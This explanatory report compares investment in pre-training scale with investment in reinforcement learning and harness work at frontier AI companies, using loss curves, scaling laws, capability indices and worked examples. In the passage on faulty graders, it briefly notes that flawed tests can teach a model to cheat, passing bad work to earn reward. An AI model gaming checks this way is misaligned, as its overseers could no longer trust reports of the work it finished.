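# Pre-training Scale and Long-Task Efficiency as Research Strategies at Frontier AI Companies

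## How a frontier model is made, and the two places to invest

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI (maker of the GPT series) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have two main ways to turn computing power, money and research time into a stronger model. They can train a better base model, the raw predictor of text and code from which their products start. Or they can take an existing base model and improve the later stages of development, until the model finishes tasks of hours or days reliably and at a low price. Every leading company does both, in proportions that differ between companies and change from year to year. Outsiders mostly had to guess at those proportions until late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published figures on how good their base models had become.

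### Pre-training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) that start out random. Software splits a huge collection of text and code into tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. At each position in the collection, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A loss function measures how well these probabilities matched the token that actually came next, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the true sequence more probable (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). After trillions of such predictions, the company has a base model.

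The tutorial *Pre-Training* points out that it is hard to predict the next move in a chess transcript without some grasp of chess, or the next line of a Python file without some grasp of programming. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

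A base model is awkward to use on its own because it only continues text. If you type in a question, it may answer it or may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

This stage requires data and computation. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the research summary *What is LLM Pretraining?*. *Pre-Training* puts a frontier run at several months and more than $500 million but gives no source, and results from 2026 make any single price doubtful. The start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for about $0.5 million, using roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Magic then spent about $4 million on a larger run, and estimated that producing an equally good base model with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost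 over $100 million. The cost therefore depends heavily on the choice of data, network design and training method, and a company can improve its base model through research as well as by adding hardware.

Training computation is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOPs in a training run by multiplying six by the number of parameters used for each token and by the number of tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 FLOPs. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOPs. In a post covered by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company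 released in 2026 fell below that threshold, some far below. A training run is also only part of the computation a company uses, since experiments, the production of artificial training data and later stages of training use the same machines.

### Loss and perplexity

Pre-training has a natural score, and much of the evidence on company strategy comes in that form. The pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to each correct next token:

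L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. The text must be held out, meaning kept out of the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by having memorised it.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate", which is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose that each word is one token and that the model is given "I" and has to predict the other three. It assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "really", 0.25 to "like" and 0.8 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. The loss is their average, about 0.77. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. "Like",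 which had the lowest probability, accounts for 60 per cent of the total. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text because writers are not fully predictable.

Loss also measures compression, because a model that predicts text better can be used to compress it into a smaller file. With base-2 logarithms, the total loss on the same three words is about 3.3 bits. Greene explains that this is the least storage anyone with the model would need to encode those words and recover them exactly.

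Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because changing either one changes the score, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For example, the losses of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) can't tell us which company has the better predictor, because OpenAI measured its models on code from its own private codebase, which Anthropic does not have. Magic corrects for the tokenizer, but not for the data set, by dividing the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. The plain loss works well enough for comparing one company's models on one fixed test set.

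### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, a company usually trains the base model on worked examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores each complete attempt, called a rollout. The grader may run tests on code the model wrote, or compare its final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make what the model wrote in high-scoring rollouts more likely and what it wrote in low-scoring ones less likely. Everything between pre-training and release is called post-training.

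According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic uses this stage to train models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. These aims can conflict. In a technical report on its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes how hard it is to train a model to refuse some requests while complying with the rest. The company included safety and helpfulness training in the same RL runs that improved the model's other abilities. Pre-training loss doesn't measure any of these results, because it is measured on the base model, before RL.

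The costs differ from those of pre-training. Someone has to design each task together with a grader that the model cannot easily fool, and Anthropic runs thousands of such environments. Much of the computation goes into producing rollouts, which can be very long for long tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* stresses the need for experiments and high-quality training data, both of which take time that a company racing its competitors may not have.

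### The harness

The finished model still only produces text. To do a job, it needs a harness, software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. In a typical coding harness, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the work is done or the budget runs out. In Raschka's account, pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge.

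Harness work can improve results considerably without a training run or any change to the model's weights. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published by the evaluation group Apollo Research in February 2025, gives two forecasts for each of three benchmarks, one for agents with little tuning and a higher one for agents with optimised tools, prompts and surrounding software. Most of the expense of harness work comes from use, because a company pays for a training run once but pays for the tokens in a long task every time a customer sets one.

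### Two measures of the finished model

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon may need only ten minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the longer test tasks also tend to demand more specialist knowledge, so a rising time horizon doesn't separate gains in expertise from gains in the ability to sustain long work.

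The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Single benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, introduced the method of joining them into one long scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

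expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. Statistical software estimates all three from the table of known results. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25 per cent and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72 per cent. The scale has an arbitrary zero point, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

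Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores because the two indices use different tests.

### The two strategies

A company can put its next unit of computing and talent into a better base model, with more data, a larger network or a better training recipe. Or it can keep its current base model and invest in RL, the harness and cheaper operation, so that the model finishes long tasks more often and at a lower cost per finished task. No frontier company does only one of these, but a company can lean heavily toward one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI leaned heavily toward the second with GPT-5. It had already trained GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, but competitors were ahead in coding and customers were impatient,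 so it scaled up post-training on a smaller model and used less total training compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

The two kinds of spending depend on each other because RL learns from differences between good and bad rollouts. If a base model solves a task once in a hundred attempts and the company samples 64 rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 per cent, and RL can reinforce that success. If the model succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.06 per cent. Nearly every batch then consists of 64 failures with identical scores, so the company pays for the rollouts but learns nothing about which to prefer. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks, though the model must already solve each easier task sometimes. RL builds on abilities that the base model already shows, if only rarely,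 so a better base model allows RL to work on more tasks.

A better base model can also increase the compute RL requires. If the model is better because it is larger, each rollout token takes more compute to generate, and Epoch AI observes that post-training experiments take more time and compute on larger, newer models. A company that has just finished a big pre-training run may therefore need months before it can make good use of the resulting model.

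Researchers disagree about how far RL could go if base models stopped improving. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human. Ivanov (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*) estimates that models with downloadable weights improve about half as fast as usual when base-model quality is held constant. Neither result settles the question for closed frontier models, but both make it unlikely that only the base model matters.

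### History to 2024

The early belief was that bigger training runs would keep producing better models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on which guessing earns 25 per cent, show why. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 scored 43.9, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023, each after a much bigger training run than the last. GPT-4 then stayed at the top of the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told an interviewer that the supply of training data had "still lots to go". A year later confidence had fallen, and Lee, who writes the newsletter, was discussing reports that large training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had produced disappointing results.

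In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI had used RL to train it to write out a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before answering. It led the ECI for a little over three months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the index began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024 and links the change to reasoning models and RL. The timing matches only loosely, since April was five months before o1's release.

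The turn away from the base model lasted until late 2025, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads the company's loss figures as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 until then came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pre-training then picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

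## What a better base model buys

A lower loss means the base model has learned more of the structure in text and code, which gives RL more to build on. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much computation each further drop in loss requires. That amount rises steeply when scale is the only thing that changes, and much of the recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

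### The scaling law

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. They trained networks of many sizes and found that loss fell along smooth, predictable curves as they added parameters, data or computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which gave the relation its best-known form:

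L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because what people write is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited network size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. On DeepMind's text, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

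Two of DeepMind's own models show how the formula works. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the two runs used about the same compute (5.0 × 10^23 and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs). The formula predicts a loss of 1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 for Gopher and 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936 for Chinchilla. Gopher's predicted loss is higher because it trained on too little data, which shows up in the third term. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on most benchmarks.

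For a fixed budget, loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, the point at which one per cent more parameters would help as much as one per cent more tokens. As the budget rises, parameters and tokens should therefore grow at nearly the same rate. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a network 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how the earlier experiments had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.

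Returns diminish quickly. The formula predicts that giving Chinchilla ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would have lowered its loss by about 0.07. Another tenfold increase would have lowered it by only about 0.05. Each tenfold increase removes roughly 30 per cent of the loss remaining above E, and requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before.

### Compute, data and algorithms

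Adding compute moves a company along this curve. The curve depends on the training data and the training recipe, so a company can also shift it downward with better data or better algorithms. Researchers usually express such a shift as a gain in compute efficiency, meaning how many times less compute the new recipe needs to match the old one.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better data from the gains from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe (the network design, optimizer and similar choices) and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOPs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is a poor measure when the training data varies.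 Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44, or nearly a doubling of efficiency every year.

These runs were at least a million times smaller than a frontier run, and Patel and Han give two reasons why the split might look different at full size. First, a small network has limited capacity, so every bad document hurts it, whereas a large one can still benefit from mediocre text. Second, much of the research on model design was meant to keep large runs stable, fast and within memory limits, rather than to save compute at small scale, and a 10^19-FLOP experiment would not show those benefits. They also did not test synthetic data, which is important here because the supply of human writing is limited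 and developers can filter the same web pages only so many times.

Frontier companies also deliberately depart from Hoffmann's split. According to Patel and Han, they train on up to 100 times more data than is optimal for the size of the network. For a given training budget, this produces a smaller model with somewhat higher loss, but the model costs less to run during RL and when serving customers.

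### From loss to ability

Loss matters to customers only as far as it predicts what a model can do. Du et al. (2024) trained models of several sizes on varying amounts of data and tested them on 12 data sets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they reached it with more parameters or more text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. A small improvement in loss can therefore bring no visible benefit on one task and a sudden benefit on another.

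Pachocki sees a similar pattern at the frontier. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he links a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's test code to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The first link was observed afterwards and the second is a forecast, with no published method for predicting a particular ability from a loss value. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Du et al. support the idea that thresholds exist, but companies learn where they are by training models that cross them.

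Loss also depends on the test text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark covering 546 kinds of English text and code because a low loss on one kind doesn't guarantee a low loss on another. If a company puts more code into its training mix, its model will predict code better but may not predict novels any better. The choice of test text may matter less for a general measure of ability. Ivanov measured open-weight models on code, web text and mixed training data, and his estimate of how ability grows at a fixed loss hardly depended on which he used.

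All of this concerns the base model. RL can give two models with the same loss very different abilities (see the next section). Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because a company can use it to forecast how strong a model will be before spending anything on later training.

### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI tested 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its private codebase. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI had adopted this kind of test while developing GPT-4.5 because models trained on the public internet have often seen public test questions or close variants of them. The table gives some of the values that overfeed.news and 机器之心 reported. The last column converts each loss L to e^−L, the geometric mean probability that the base model gave to the correct next token.

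| Model | Date | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The line is nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. It starts to fall with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, so most of the drop came later in 2026.

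The improvement from 41 to 47 per cent applies to every token, so its effect compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the difference in loss between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra adds up to 14.1, which means the newer base model typically gives the actual passage a probability more than a million times higher.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these points. In the analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new pace, loss falls as much in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old one. The fit leaves out the internal model, which lies lower still. The second slope is about seven times as steep as the first, but this ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring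 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A range about that wide is to be expected with so few models on the steep part.

If the new pace held, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, in under three months, and to 0.68, the bottom, in about four. Whether the pace holds depends on what caused it.

### Why the loss fell faster

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that METR should have started from a fairly mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI, after failing to scale up pre-training for about two years, fixed the problems, applied a backlog of improvements and finally used computing capacity that had been growing in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months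 separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more.

If a backlog explains the whole break, OpenAI's average slope over the full period is a better guide to its future than the recent slope, because a backlog can only be used up once. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, that average is about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent slope and twice the earlier one.

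The alternative is that pre-training research has become faster, for example because AI systems now do more of the work. Patel and Han relay a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that makes this plausible. He said that many past improvements in training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by trying variants and measuring the results. Pachocki seems to expect fast progress to continue, since he thinks a similar surge of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

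gw's account fits the timing well and needs no new cause, so I would treat it as the default, though it can't exclude some acceleration in research on top. Several more OpenAI releases would help to tell them apart. A return to a gentle slope would favour the backlog.

### Why the capability indices did not follow

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows benchmark scores rising faster from early 2026, even though base models seem to have improved much faster that year. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the ECI did speed up in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

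METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. A model's benchmark score depends on the quality of its base model and on how much it gains from writing more tokens before it answers. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as are useful, within broad limits, so they reflect both kinds of progress. Loss reflects only base model quality, and Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce it. From 2024 OpenAI's models may have advanced mainly by making better use of long reasoning, and in 2026 mainly through better base models. Index scores could then have risen steadily even though neither kind of progress was steady.

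METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis accounts for both mismatches, the flat loss of 2024 and the steep one of 2026. Rescoring the same models with a tight cap on output tokens would be an easy test. If the hypothesis is right, the break of early 2026 should also appear in the benchmark scores. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found its models complete more tasks without any chain of thought as their loss falls, which gives the hypothesis some support.

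The ECI's arbitrary scale is another possible explanation. A drop of 0.1 in loss may not be worth the same number of points at 0.9 as at 0.8, so a straight line on one chart can correspond to a bend on the other even if both measure the same progress.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its figures on 4 December 2026. Like OpenAI, it used its own code as the test. The values below come from 机器之心's report on the charts.

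| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
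| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

METR concludes in its updated analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had kept improving while OpenAI had not. The evidence for a speed-up depends heavily on the internal models, which improved by 0.013 in the three months from August to November. The released models took from April to the autumn to improve by the same amount.

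These values can't be compared with OpenAI's because the test code and the tokenizers differ. A direct comparison would rank Claude 1, with a loss of 0.313 in early 2023, above OpenAI's best internal model, with 0.732. Repetitive code is easier to predict, and a different tokenizer can by itself change the loss per token substantially. If two equally good models both have a total loss of 200 on the same file, the one whose tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens has a loss per token of 0.80, and the one whose tokenizer splits it into 400 has a loss per token of 0.50.

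oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, both relay Anthropic's advice to compare only the slopes or shapes of the curves. Even slopes need some care, since a tokenizer that halves the loss also halves every change in it. Percentage changes avoid this problem as long as each company's tokenizer stays the same or the company corrects for the change. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell by 15 per cent. From GPT-4o, released a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's fell by 16 per cent. With each company's best internal model as the end point, both falls come to 19 per cent.

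The close match is probably partly a coincidence, because the unpredictable part of the loss, E, may make up a larger share of one company's total than of the other's. But it fits gw's account fairly well. OpenAI would have made about as much progress as Anthropic since mid-2024, but later and in a shorter time.

### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and raises two concerns of his own.

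One is the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about twice as many distinct tokens, for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, its chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If o200k produced 3 per cent fewer tokens, for instance, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 per cl100k token, and the flat stretch of the chart would start slightly later and at a slightly lower loss.

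The fall in loss per token in 2026, from 0.902 to 0.761, is much harder to explain by a change of tokenizer. If prediction had not improved, OpenAI would have needed a new tokenizer that splits the same code into about 19 per cent more tokens. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the loss per byte, as Magic does.

The other concern is that the test set, which OpenAI describes as small, makes each score less certain. But every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult file raises all the scores and has little effect on the differences between them. Random error would also tend to scatter the points above and below the trend, whereas the 2026 models' scores keep falling.

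A biased sample would be more troubling than a small one. If engineers wrote the test files recently, the files use libraries and conventions that GPT-4 could not have learned, and newer models would look better partly because their training data is more recent. If earlier GPT models helped write the files, that could also favour later models trained on similar output. Either effect could make the right-hand end of the curve steeper, even if OpenAI kept the test files out of training. Scoring the same 13 models on code written before 2022 would be a good check.

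Loss also fell at Anthropic in 2026, on different code and with different models, so base models probably improved at both companies. The exact ratio between OpenAI's old and new slopes is much less certain.

### Better pre-training or a bigger run

None of these charts shows how much computation each model's training took, so readers can't distinguish the effect of better pre-training from that of a bigger training run. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis.

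Almost any mixture of scale and research could have produced the drop in loss from 0.902 to 0.761, because the compute needed to achieve it by scale alone depends on E for OpenAI's test code, which nobody outside the company knows. Under Hoffmann's exponents, the part of the loss above E shrinks roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. OpenAI would therefore have needed about 3 times as much compute if E were zero, about 18 times as much if it were 0.5, and about 66 times as much if it were 0.6. These figures are only illustrations, since Hoffmann fitted the exponents to different text and an older training recipe.

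The evidence for Anthropic is better. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. That is still a lot of compute, enough to train a network that uses 330 billion parameters per token on 50 trillion tokens. But Anthropic's best models improved considerably in 2026, and many of them didn't need more than that. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. He thinks they have contributed so much to ability in recent years that a model's loss is now a far better guide to its strength than its total training compute. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOPs.

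Magic's fiftyfold saving on a base model comparable to DeepSeek V4 Pro, described earlier, supports the same conclusion, as does a comparison in Anthropic's figures. Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5.1, released a month earlier, and a smaller base model than Fable 5.2. If Anthropic kept its Fable models at roughly the same size, it achieved that lower loss with a smaller base model.

The scope of the 10^26 figure is less certain. California's SB 53 counts RL and other later training with the original run, and McCandlish made the comparison with regulation in mind, so his figure probably includes RL too. But Kaplan lists RL, experiments and synthetic data among the activities that still require vast amounts of compute. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the total for the smaller model's run may leave out the compute that went into the larger one. A company could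 therefore use an enormous amount of compute overall even if the figure for each model is low.

McCandlish also said "most," not all. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, and the small ones, such as Haiku 5.5, could easily make up a majority on their own. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on the AECI against 174.6 for Fable 5.1, so it advanced the frontier among Claude releases without belonging to the largest class. The statement would be true if Opus 5.5 was below 10^26 FLOPs and the Fable and Mythos models were above that. Anthropic may still rely on very large runs for its strongest models while using better recipes to give smaller ones much of the same ability.

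## What reinforcement learning adds to the same base model

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss before RL begins, so their loss curves leave out what a model gains afterwards. Those gains can be large. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 predicts code about as well as GPT-4o, which was released eleven months earlier, but it solves far harder problems. RL accounts for much of the difference, though how much depends on what else OpenAI changed between the two models.

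### One round of training on a long task

Frontier companies keep their exact training methods secret, but published methods follow a common pattern. For example, the task might be to fix a bug in a large program.

Engineers first build an environment with a sealed-off copy of the program, the tools a programmer would use, a written description of the fault, and tests that the model can't see.

The model then attempts the task, and this attempt is called a rollout. It reads the description and issues commands through the harness one at a time, perhaps starting with a search for a function name. A long task can take several hundred commands and several hundred thousand tokens before the model reports that it has finished or reaches its limit. The software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated rollouts on the same task take different paths. The training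 system collects a group of rollouts for each task, say eight.

The system then automatically runs the hidden tests on each of the eight repaired programs and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight programs pass every test.

A reward means little until the system compares it with the rewards of the other attempts. In a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each rollout i gets an advantage:

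A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase this sum:

Σ_i A_i Σ_t ln p(token t of rollout i | everything before it)

The inner sum covers only the tokens the model wrote, not the output of its tools. The logarithm is the same as in the pre-training loss, where the model learns to make other people's text more probable. Here the model learns from its own text, weighted by how well each attempt turned out. Most methods also cap the size of each adjustment so that one lucky group of attempts can't change the model much. The updated model then attempts new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

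### Why long tasks are hard to train on

Each rollout takes a lot of computation and yields very little information. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOPs for every parameter the model uses, and training on one takes about six. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 64 rollouts of 400,000 tokens each would therefore take about 5 × 10^18 FLOPs, before any update to the weights, and produce 64 pass-or-fail results. The same computation could pre-train the model on about 8.5 million tokens, each with a correct answer to learn from.

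Long rollouts also can't always be sped up with extra hardware. If a task involves compiling a large program or waiting for an experiment, the slowest rollout can delay the whole group. Developers can keep some machines generating rollouts while others update the weights, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself.

A second difficulty is working out which steps contributed to success. In the example above, every token in a successful rollout gets the same advantage of 1.73. If the model followed a false lead for a hundred commands before it found the bug, the update makes the false lead more likely too. Over many rollouts these errors tend to cancel out, because false leads occur in failures as well as successes. But a longer rollout contains more irrelevant steps, so the system needs more rollouts to identify the useful steps.

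One remedy is to train a second network to estimate the chance of success at each point. If its estimate rises from 20 to 60 per cent after a command, that command gets a credit of 0.4. But the network must evaluate half-finished work, which can be about as hard as doing the work. Engineers can also reward intermediate steps, but each reward needs its own reliable check.

Models also succeed less often on longer tasks. If a model can't recover from mistakes and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes about 5 per cent of 300-step tasks. At 99.5 per cent per step it finishes 22 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 74 per cent. Real models recover from some mistakes, and noticing and fixing errors is probably among the most useful habits RL on long tasks can teach.

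The check used to grade the model's work may also pass bad work or reject good work. Suppose a model fixes a bug in 1 per cent of its rollouts, and the tests wrongly pass 2 per cent of the failures. Out of 10,000 rollouts, 100 real fixes and 198 false ones pass, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to bad work. If the model could already fix the bug half the time, the same tests would pass 5,000 real fixes and only 100 false ones. Faulty checks therefore do the most damage on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, where the company most wants it to improve. They can also teach a model to cheat, a safety problem covered in a later section.

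### Similar loss, different ability

Despite these difficulties, models with nearly the same loss have had very different abilities. Kaplan cites several such cases in his reply to OpenAI, and 机器之心 reports the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. The last column adds Epoch AI's public ECI scores with confidence intervals.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
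| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |

Loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the AECI rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four OpenAI models, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 both outperformed GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's formula for expected benchmark scores indicates how large these gaps are. A model with GPT-4o's public score should get about 3 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, compared with 15 per cent for a model with GPT-4.5's score, 34 per cent for one with o1's and 57 per cent for one with o3's.

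Better pre-training also still improved performance. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points without having been trained to reason at length before answering. Its low loss gave it a higher starting point from which OpenAI could have done more RL. According to Faisal, Kaplan's summary is that loss usually indicates the least a model will be able to do, but not the most.

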